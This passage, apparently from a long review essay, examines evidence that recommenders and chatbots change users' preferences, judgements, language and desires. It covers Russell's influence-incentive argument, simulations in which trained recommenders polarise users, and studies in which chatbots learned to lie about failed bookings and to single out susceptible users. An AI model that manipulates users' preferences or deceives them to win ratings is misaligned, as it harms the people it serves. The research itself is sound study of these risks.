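This makes the Meta experiments weaker evidence against lasting effects, but it doesn't make them evidence for such effects. Facebook's algorithm may never have changed political attitudes much. Gauthier and colleagues point out that paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 did reduce polarisation, perhaps because leaving also removed the accounts they had followed. But people who leave Facebook also lose posts from their friends and gain free time, so that study doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

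Randomised trials can also miss effects that spread between people. Pappalardo and colleagues note that recommendations still indirectly affect people in a control group through the choices of those who received them. If X's algorithm encourages politicians to post angrier messages, for example, people on the chronological feed will see them too, and comparing the two feeds would not reveal that effect. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the platform may have used data from people in the campaign to adjust everyone's recommendations, which would have made the experiment understate the campaign's effect.

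### The case for users' own demand

One argument that recommenders get too much credit, or too much blame, is that they mostly save people the trouble of searching. A shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon might click on a recommended hat. Counting clicks would attribute that visit to the recommender, but she might have searched for a hat anyway. Amit Sharma, Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts, in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), estimated that at least 75 per cent of the activity from such clicks on Amazon would probably have happened without the recommendations.

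The YouTube studies support a similar view, because real people chose more partisan videos than the recommender offered to bots with the same history. Liu and colleagues also cite research showing that people often reached YouTube videos through links on other sites, and that viewers of extremist channels tended to subscribe to those channels. On X, Democrats hardly changed their opinions even though the algorithm showed them more conservative posts too. If Luo and colleagues are right about the sleep reminders, the platform increased viewing by giving people more of what they already wanted.

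Demand probably explains much of what people consume, especially when they know what they are looking for. It is a less convincing explanation when someone opens an endless feed with nothing particular in mind. Demand alone also cannot explain a difference between randomly assigned groups, because on average both groups wanted the same things at the start. The shift in opinions on X and the extra late-night viewing in China therefore would not have happened without a change in the feed, even if existing wants determined who responded to it.

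Earlier recommendations may also have influenced what people now want. A bot that watches the videos in someone's history reproduces any influence past recommendations had on what that person watched. A subscription to an extremist channel may have begun years ago with a recommended video. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so studies of the newer version can't show how the older one affected people who still use the site. The demand-side argument explains what a recommender adds today better than it explains where people's tastes came from.

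### How to measure a change in preference

To measure a preference shift, researchers should start with people who haven't yet used the recommender. A music service could randomly give some new subscribers recommendations with plenty of jazz, others recommendations with no extra jazz, and a third group only a search box. Every few weeks for six months, everyone would hear the same pairs of unlabelled tracks and choose which they would rather hear again. Because all the groups would choose between the same tracks, differences in their options could not directly explain the results.

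As in Ruth's case, the researchers would also need to compare how much listeners expected to enjoy a track with how much they did, correct listeners' false beliefs about jazz, and occasionally move the play button to see who was acting out of habit.

At the end of the experiment, the service would give everyone the same recommendations and an empty library, then repeat the comparisons several months later. If the group that had received more jazz still preferred it, and researchers found no other explanation in the other checks, that would be good evidence of a lasting change in preference.

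The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual significance threshold, researchers need about $15.7/d^2$ people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.12, the size of the overall shift on X, requires about 1,100 people per group who stay to the end, and detecting an effect half as large requires about 4,400. The electronic-music experiment, with 110 people in two groups, could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

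In a political version, researchers could ask people to rank the same policy areas several times, test what they believe about each one, and restore their original lists of followed accounts before the final survey. Platforms are in the best position to run such studies because they already try out recommenders on random groups of users. But Pappalardo and colleagues note that those trials usually aim to increase engagement, and that outside researchers have little access to the results.

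## The argument that AI systems gain by changing what people want

A feed can change people by accident, much as a new road changes where they shop. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a stronger claim. He argued that software trained to win clicks can score higher by changing its users than by serving them, so training will tend to produce software that changes them. The argument has five premises:

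1. People's preferences respond to what a system shows them.
2. Some preferences are easier to satisfy or predict than others.
3. The system's objective rewards satisfaction or engagement later on, when the user's preferences may have changed.
4. Training can find strategies that pay off through that change.
5. Nothing in the objective counts against those strategies.

Nobody at the company has to want this outcome, or even know about it.

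### Whether the premises are true

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research that supports the first premise. After a difficult choice, for example, people often come to like what they chose more and what they rejected less, mostly when their preferences were weak to begin with. A newcomer's taste in jazz should therefore be easier to change than that of someone who has collected records for thirty years. Some of the other evidence is less relevant. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their preferences have changed in a lasting way. The first premise is well supported as a general statement, but it doesn't establish how much a recommender can change what anyone wants.

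The argument also works if the system changes beliefs or moods instead of preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This broader argument is harder to rebut, but evidence for it does not always show that preferences have changed.

In support of the second premise, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. Predictability also matters. In their 2022 simulation, users with some tastes choose more randomly than users with others. Suppose a user sees two equally common clips, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0. She would pick the better clip 73 per cent of the time with one set of tastes from the simulation, and 98 per cent of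 the time with another. Russell thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable in this way. They may be, but someone who watches only cricket highlights is predictable too, and the second premise alone doesn't imply that systems gain by making people extreme.

The third premise depends on the system's horizon, the number of future steps that count towards its score. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube moved from click rates to watch time and session length around 2011–12. Session length includes what a viewer does after the current video, but a session may last only an evening, and tastes probably take longer to change. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase its total reward over a series of actions, can use longer horizons. By 2022 YouTube and Meta, among others, had worked on recommenders trained this way, and Carroll and colleagues note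 that they performed significantly better in real use. Outsiders seldom know how long a horizon such a system uses.

The fourth premise needs the most evidence. One clip has a tiny effect on what someone likes next month, and everything else in her life affects it too, so the benefit of changing her preferences may be too small for the system to detect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats Russell's claim about social media as a hypothesis and suggests that the systems of the time were mostly incapable of serious tampering. AI systems are much more capable now, but they still have to learn from the same noisy records.

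The fifth premise is true of an objective that contains only engagement. It is less true of ChatGPT, whose main reward signal limited flattery until OpenAI's April 2025 update weakened that signal. A user's resistance also counts against changing her at first, because she clicks less while the system shows her things she doesn't yet like. Once her preferences have changed, that resistance disappears from the data.

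### Incentive, intention and accident

A system has an influence incentive when changing the user's preferences would raise its score on its training objective. The incentive depends on the objective and the user, so a recommender can have one without having any plan or any representation of what a preference is. Similarly, a greengrocer who charges by weight earns more from wet lettuce even if he hasn't noticed.

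*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls influence intentional when a system has an incentive to exert it and does so. This technical definition applies to any system, however it works inside, so calling influence intentional in this sense does not imply that the system is aware.

Influence is accidental when the change in what a person wants doesn't help the system's score. For example, a recommender might play Ruth jazz because she already likes it, and she might then grow fonder of jazz without this improving the recommender's score. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a way to distinguish accidental influence from influence that the system exploits. Researchers would train the same recommender in two simulated worlds that are identical except that recommendations can change the user only in the first. If the two trained systems would ever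 recommend different things, the one from the first world is exploiting its influence. This is a good test in a simulation, but researchers can't run it on real people because they can't stop recommendations from changing them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) add in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an incentive may exist without affecting what a system does. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise the system's score, *revealed* if training would teach that behaviour given enough data and capacity, and *pursued* if the trained system behaves that way. They also point out that a recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away the users who are hardest to predict, even if nobody's taste changes.

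### Rewards that change with the person

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, moves to a new state and receives a reward from a fixed function $R$. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed function with a family of functions $R_\theta$. Here $\theta$ stands for everything about a person that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change $\theta$ as well as $s$:

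$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Clicks and viewing time come from the user as she is at that moment, so a recommender trained on total engagement over $H$ steps is in effect maximising

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H).$$

The subscript on $R$ changes from step to step because each step counts according to the preferences she has by then.

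Suppose the music app can play Ruth either an album or its endless mix each evening. The table shows how much engagement the app gets.

| Ruth's preference | Album | Endless mix |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers albums | 6 | 2 |
| Prefers the mix | 1 | 9 |

She starts out preferring albums, but after one evening of the mix she permanently prefers it. If the app plays albums for $H$ evenings, it scores $6H$. If it plays the mix throughout, it scores 2 on the first evening and 9 on each evening after that, or $9H-7$ in total. Over two evenings, albums score 12 and the mix 11. Over three, the mix scores 20 and albums 18, and over thirty, the mix scores 263 and albums 180. Even if there were a 30 per cent chance that she would cancel her subscription after the first evening of the mix, the mix would still average about 185 over thirty evenings, slightly more than albums.

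Real people's tastes rarely change in one evening. If Ruth had to hear the mix on $k$ evenings before she came to prefer it, converting her would be worthwhile only when $H > 7k/3$. With $k=10$, the horizon has to be at least 24 evenings. With $k=400$, it has to be over two and a half years, and few companies are likely to train a recommender with a horizon that long. The incentive to influence people therefore depends on how quickly their tastes change, which researchers assume in simulations and have barely measured in field experiments.

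Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that cannot be undone. If the system can average more reward after the change than it ever could without the change, then a long enough horizon creates an influence incentive. In Ruth's case, the system can average 9 with the change and 6 without it.

Under Ruth's original preferences, thirty evenings of the mix are worth 60 and thirty evenings of albums are worth 180. Under her new preferences, the mix is worth 270 and albums are worth 30. The mathematics does not determine which set of preferences to judge by, and the 2024 paper compares eight possible answers and finds a fault in each.

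### Why the next click can still change people

If the app counts only tonight's engagement, it will play Ruth an album, which scores 6 rather than 2. A system with a one-step horizon isn't rewarded for what happens later, so it gains nothing by sacrificing engagement now to change her. But it can still change her by accident, and some changes increase engagement immediately. For example, a headline can make a reader angry enough to click, and the system counts that click in the same step.

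A system with a short horizon also fails to account for the later harm its influence causes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets more engagement today but leaves the user disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that optimizes only for the next step chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Avoiding this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore remove the incentive to recommend clickbait but create a different harmful incentive.

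Krueger and colleagues found that the way developers choose between systems can also reintroduce an incentive. They tested this with a simple game in which a program can cooperate or defect at each step. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately but gains a full point at the next step. The researchers trained programs only on their immediate reward, so the programs should have learned to defect, and almost all did.

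The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to cooperate was often still benefiting from that cooperation when the learners were compared, so it tended to be copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward. Some programs learned to cooperate even without this selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a common training method, the program cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it mostly repeated its previous action, it mostly recorded the results of cooperating after cooperating and defecting after defecting. This made cooperation look better than it was at that step.

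In this game, cooperation stands for any sacrifice that improves the system's later situation, such as playing Ruth the mix until she likes it. The experiments don't show that retraining a model on new data is enough to bring back an influence incentive. The danger arises mainly when somebody chooses between versions of a system using results that the versions' own earlier behaviour has affected. A company could easily do this without population-based training. For example, a team might try ten recommenders for two months each, all trained only to win the next click, and keep the one whose users watch most at the end. That recommender may be the one that happened to make people easiest to please.

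### What training has found in simulations

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and were more likely to return if they liked what they saw. Adding selection between learners made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of people using the service change faster and further. The researchers had built both kinds of change into the simulation, so their result shows that selection increased these changes but not that the changes would occur in reality.

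In the 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that looked only one step ahead with one trained by reinforcement learning over a longer horizon. The long-horizon system got more engagement (7.49 against 5.71) and pushed users' preferences towards a single point. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the short-horizon system. The short-horizon system pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not all real settings will be like that.

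Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender shows a learned strategy more clearly. It chose 30 political posts for each simulated user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Each post from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. For left-wing users, the trained system mostly used the first quarter of the posts to identify their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they liked, because it could not polarise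 them.

The system found this strategy without anyone describing it, which supports the fourth premise. However, the strategy worked only because Kasirzadeh and Evans had assumed that opposing posts polarise people. If such posts made people more moderate instead, showing them would just waste a quarter of the session. A simple rival strategy, which chose posts at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further reason for concern, because training produced a strategy that polarises people when one that didn't could have done about as well. The comparison is imperfect, because around three of the rival's ten random posts would also have come from the opposing side.

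The same argument applies to chatbots. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant usually targets a user's current preferences and ignores how it may be changing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Within a few rounds, the chatbots learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward them for it. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, a chatbot learned to treat them differently and behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the problem.

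Most of this behaviour was lying or flattery in conversations of one or two exchanges, which can win a good rating without changing what anyone wants. In one setting closer to Russell's argument, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of a risky action so that the user would try it, enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards, though Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. The chatbots also had unusually clear cues about whom to target, because the background text for susceptible users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent. The experiment shows how readily chatbots learn through training to exploit weaknesses in users' feedback, but it provides less evidence about how often real users have those weaknesses.

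### Whether any deployed system does this

Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed system has learned to change what people want because doing so raises its score. Companies may have relevant unpublished evidence. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate people's preferences in practice, and the best-known cases since then do not provide that measurement.

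In the sleep-reminder experiment that Luo and colleagues published in June 2026, the platform's staff started the campaign, and the researchers think the recommender detected tastes that people already had. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 is closer to what the argument describes, because training on users' ratings probably contributed to it. But people may have already liked being flattered, and OpenAI's account does not show that the model made them want it more.

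In its first statement about that update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible response to flattery that people later regret, but it also lengthens the horizon, and in Russell's argument a long horizon makes it worthwhile to change what users want. A company that tries to increase long-term satisfaction should check whether people are more satisfied because the chatbot has improved or because they now expect something different from it.

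To establish that a deployed system acts on an incentive to influence its users, researchers would have to show that the users changed, that the change raised the system's score, and that the system would have behaved differently if training had not rewarded that gain.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers can shorten the horizon, which rules out any strategy that takes longer than the horizon to work but still allows clickbait and other quick forms of influence. A shorter horizon can also make a system worse at things people want from it. A language tutor has to set exercises that are dull today but useful in a month, and a tutor trained only on how much students enjoy today's lesson would avoid them.

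Even when learners are trained to pursue only short-term reward, selecting between versions of them can favor those that sacrifice it for later gains. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice would go to whichever learner came next. This greatly reduced the problem in their simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news recommender.

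A penalty on induced preference shifts changes how recommendations are scored without changing the system's horizon. Carroll and colleagues scored each recommendation by the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, giving the three scores equal weight. The long-horizon system's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, below that of the unpenalised short-horizon system, but the value of its recommendations by users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the system on a model of users learned from past choices, which is encouraging because a company would have no access to users' real preferences.

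The size of the penalty is hard to set. Suppose the music app scores each evening by Ruth's current engagement plus $w$ times the evening's value by her original preferences. An evening of albums is then worth $6+6w$ while she prefers albums, and an evening of the mix is worth $9+2w$ after the app converts her. Over a long horizon, the app no longer gains by converting her when $w$ is above 0.75. But suppose she comes to prefer the mix on her own, perhaps through a friend. The mix is then worth $9+2w$ and albums are worth $1+6w$, so if $w$ is above 2, the app will keep playing her albums she no longer wants. Any value between 0.75 and 2 works for Ruth, but the range would be different for another listener, and the company would not know what it was. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection to systems that rely on an old model of someone's tastes, since a user who becomes interested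 in politics on her own would still see very little of it.

Farquhar and colleagues would remove the gain from changing preferences instead of penalising the change. They call a person's preferences "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be and easy for a deliberate strategy to do harm by changing them. Their method scores an action as if those preferences had developed as they would have under some default action, so nobody has to decide which preferences are good. If the default is to play albums, Ruth would have gone on preferring them, so the mix scores 2 every evening however much she comes to like it. Thirty evenings of the mix then score 60, against 180 for albums, and the app gains nothing by converting her.

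A system trained this way can still change people by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be hard to change by accident even if they are easy to change on purpose, like a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it. How to prove this in any particular case is an unsolved problem. Removing the incentive will not be enough if accidental influence is harmful too, as it was in the simulations where short-horizon recommenders narrowed people's interests.

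The method also depends on knowing what someone would have wanted if the system had acted differently. Experiments alone cannot establish this beyond a single step, so developers have to rely on assumptions about how preferences change. They must also choose a default for comparison. Ruth's tastes would have turned out somewhat different with random recommendations, a list in order of release date, or no app at all, and none of these outcomes is obviously the taste she would have had without anyone's influence.

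## What chatbots do to judgement, language and desire

Researchers have run several randomised experiments on how chatbots and related programs affect people, but they measured different things. After a month of evening conversations with a chatbot, someone might misread a friend's mood (a change in judgement), say "surpass" more often (language), favour a new tax (opinion) or miss the chatbot when it is offline (desire). Only the last is clearly a preference shift. People often treat evidence of one change as evidence of another, but someone can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without its opinions, or learn its mistakes without growing fond of it.

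### Judgement

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, they tracked a small error as it passed from people to an AI system and then to other people. Participants saw each set of twelve faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

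1. Fifty people called 53 per cent of the sets more sad, which is a slight bias.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier on those people's 5,000 answers. It called 65 per cent of new sets more sad.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone and called 49.9 per cent of the sets more sad. They then did 300 more trials, in which they answered, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. In the first block of these trials they called 51 per cent of the sets more sad, and in the last block 61 per cent.

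The percentages in step 3 count only the answers people gave before they saw the classifier's, so they show that people had learned its bias rather than copied its answers. This happened even though people could earn a bonus for good performance.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the people it learned from were inconsistent. If it could learn nothing from the faces, its best strategy would be to answer "more sad" every time, since that would match 53 per cent of the answers it learned from. Glickman and Sharot tested this case by training a classifier on random answers, 53 per cent of them "more sad", and it classified every set as more sad. When they trained one on correct answers with 3 per cent switched, its bias was only 3 per cent. Chatbot developers also train models on the judgements of raters who often disagree, so the models might exaggerate raters' biases in a similar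 way, though this experiment didn't test that.

Other participants saw a person's answers instead of the classifier's. The people who gave these answers had been less biased than the classifier, so the researchers also switched the labels to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
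|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Classifier | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Person | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Person | Person | No significant change | (51.5% on average) |

Both the answers and their labels influenced participants. When participants disagreed with a person's answer, they changed their minds 11 per cent of the time if they knew it came from a person and 32 per cent of the time if they thought it came from an AI.

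In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

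The experiment closest to everyday use involved Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. There was no such rise among participants who saw abstract patterns instead.

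None of these systems was a chatbot, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effects last. In the experiment with faces, they also ran the loop only once and didn't train a second classifier on the new participants' answers. The bias might have kept growing, or people might have corrected it with practice, as they tended to when they worked alone.

### Language

It is hard to tell from recent writing whether people have started to sound like chatbots, because a chatbot may have written it. So Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied unscripted talk in 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They collected 22 million words, half from before 2022 and half from after it, and counted how often speakers used 20 words that LLMs overuse. On a weighted average, these words became about 23 per cent more common, while 87 of their synonyms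 hardly changed in frequency.

The results for single words are less consistent. Five became significantly more common, including "boast" and "surpass", but "delve" did not, and "realm" and "crucial" became less common. "Align" may have become more common because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values. Most of the words are also rare; "surpass", for example, went from about 15 uses to about 41 in the whole collection. The researchers took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast in both periods, but some podcasts' episodes changed length. Lex Fridman's share of the words grew from 21 to 31 per cent, so some of the change in word use may reflect who was talking.

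Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and there is no comparison group of speakers who never encountered its writing. Xie and Alanwar are more confident. Citing other research, they write that the words ChatGPT uses often "rose abruptly" in spontaneous speech, and they conclude that language models now help to maintain human language. The podcasts suggest a less uniform change. To find its cause, researchers would have to follow the same speakers for years and record how much AI text they read.

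On the web, the change is larger but harder to attribute to people. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages through a program that detects AI writing. In July 2026 it flagged 10 per cent of pages, and 35 per cent of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the analysis, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and these are not a random selection. The program also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake.

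Since 2023, em dashes have become about twice as common on new pages, and phrases such as "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common. This could happen even if no one had changed how they write. If a third of new pages came from chatbots that used four times as many dashes as people do, the average number of dashes would double.

The rate of words typical of AI fell from 28 to 26 per 10,000 between late 2025 and 2026. Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) quotes Bestvater's suggestion that human writers may be changing their style to avoid sounding like AI. The drop could also come from newer models that use these words less.

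LLMs can also change what a text means. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to an LLM. Heavy users' essays stayed neutral on the question nearly 70 per cent more often. However, the researchers randomly assigned access, not heavy use, and people with no strong view about money may be more willing to let an LLM write the essay.

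In a second test, the researchers gave three LLMs 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, along with an expert's comments, and compared the LLMs' revisions with the students' own. The students made fairly small changes in many directions, whereas the LLMs made large changes in much the same direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their disadvantages. An LLM told to correct only the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

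That is a serious error for a proofreader. The overall comparison is harder to interpret, because its measure of meaning is also affected by style, and because the models were given comments on the essays' content along with the instruction to correct only grammar. The three models were also among their makers' smaller ones. A neutral essay also doesn't show that its writer's opinions have become neutral.

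### Opinion

A writing assistant can change its user's opinion as well as the text. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that favoured one answer. In a survey afterwards, the writers' views leaned towards that answer. Chatbots that argue openly can also be persuasive. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

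In most such experiments, however, the researchers arrange the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a natural opportunity to persuade. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

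Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The effect of covert argument was just statistically significant across the full set of three questions, but the 1-point shift on this question was not.

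After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. This low exposure explains only part of why the covert argument had less effect than the open conversation. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the estimated effect of being in the group, 0.034, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who received the argument, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

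Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people in the covert group might have last encountered the argument weeks earlier. Among users who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, about two fifths of that of the open conversation. These users may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a separate test on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks. Some of the open conversation's 21-point shift would probably have faded as well, so covert persuasion may not be quite as weak in comparison as it looks.

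Although the persuasion was restrained, the covert group thought the chatbot more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. A company willing to take more risks could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, train it to persuade, or slant the sources it uses. Even a tiny effect could decide a very close election.

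Turning on X's algorithm shifted people's political answers more than three times as much as the covert chatbot did. The studies covered different issues, so the comparison is rough, but a feed could plausibly have more influence because it sets the subject, while a chatbot mostly answers what its user asks. As with X's feed, the chatbot may have changed what people believed without changing what they wanted from government.

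### Desire

People can want something more while enjoying it less, as some gamblers do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots have this effect. They altered the internal activity of one language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

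After each conversation, participants rated how engaging it was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth session. People with warm versions rated their sadness when conversations ended 6 points higher on average, and this difference grew slightly over the month. By the end they were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how inclined they had been at the start. A moderately warm version was more appealing than the warmest one and produced the most attachment. By the researchers' measure, typical chatbots released in 2025 were closest to that moderately warm version.

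The interest in future companionship is the best evidence in this section of a preference shift, because it comes from a randomized experiment and concerns what people wanted. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference a month later. Still, a month with a warm chatbot may have helped some people discover that they enjoy such company, rather than given them a new desire. The participants also reported intentions, which people often don't act on.

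The evidence that wanting and liking diverged is weaker. At the end of the month, people still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants wanted their chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they call a sign of developing dependency. But in their data, wanting rose in 68 per cent of participants and liking fell in 41 per cent. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28 per cent would show both ($0.68 \times 0.41$), which is more than the 23 per cent observed.

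Comparing the versions is more informative. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who used warm chatbots than among those who used cold ones, or one extra person in every 23. The effect is small, and the statistical evidence for it is modest (one-sided p = 0.025).

Warm chatbots did not detectably improve users' emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed personal problems ended up with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Developers who choose models by ratings of single conversations would therefore measure warmth when it is most appealing and miss what happens over the following weeks.

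Another four-week randomised trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, compared text with two kinds of voice and varied what people talked about. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), both the medium and the topic affected emotional dependence, and people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent. Heavy users in such studies also tend to be lonelier, but because they chose how much to use the chatbot, loneliness may lead to heavy use, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both.

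A 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that flattering chatbots can make users less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. Users still trusted and preferred these chatbots, so a company that trained on these preferences would reward advice that may harm users' friendships. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, a randomised trial running through 2026, will test whether months of chatbot use change what people expect of one another.

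### Beliefs that a user and a chatbot reinforce

In a *folie à deux*, two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that she suspects her colleagues are plotting against her. The chatbot tends to agree with users because it was trained on people's ratings, so it says her suspicion is understandable. She takes this as confirmation from an impartial source and writes back with more conviction. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation, which now contains more suspicion, so its next reply is likely to support her belief more strongly. If she also stops discussing it with friends, nobody interrupts the process.

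Dohnány and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated conversations, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a worried employee and another playing the chatbot. More paranoid messages from either side led to more paranoid replies from the other. This is fair evidence of how a chatbot may respond to a paranoid user, but little evidence of how a person would respond to a paranoid chatbot, because no real person took part. The researchers had also told both copies how suspicious or inquisitive to be.

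Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania. But emerging mania may itself lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night, so these cases can't establish whether the chatbot contributed to the illness. The researchers acknowledge that much of their account is speculative and that nobody knows how common such loops are. Their paper gives doctors good reason to ask patients about chatbots, but it can't be used to estimate the risk to an ordinary user.

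### The lock-in hypothesis

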